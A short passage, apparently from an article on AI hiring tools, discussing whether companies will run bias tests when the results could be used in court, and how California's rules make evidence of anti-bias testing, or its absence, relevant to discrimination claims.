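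Finally, a company that must keep its bias tests may decide not to run any, since a bad result could end up in court. Vendors can already keep such tests confidential through their lawyers, as Workday did. California's rules give employers a reason to test, because they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. That evidence includes how good and how recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that never tested may therefore have to explain why.
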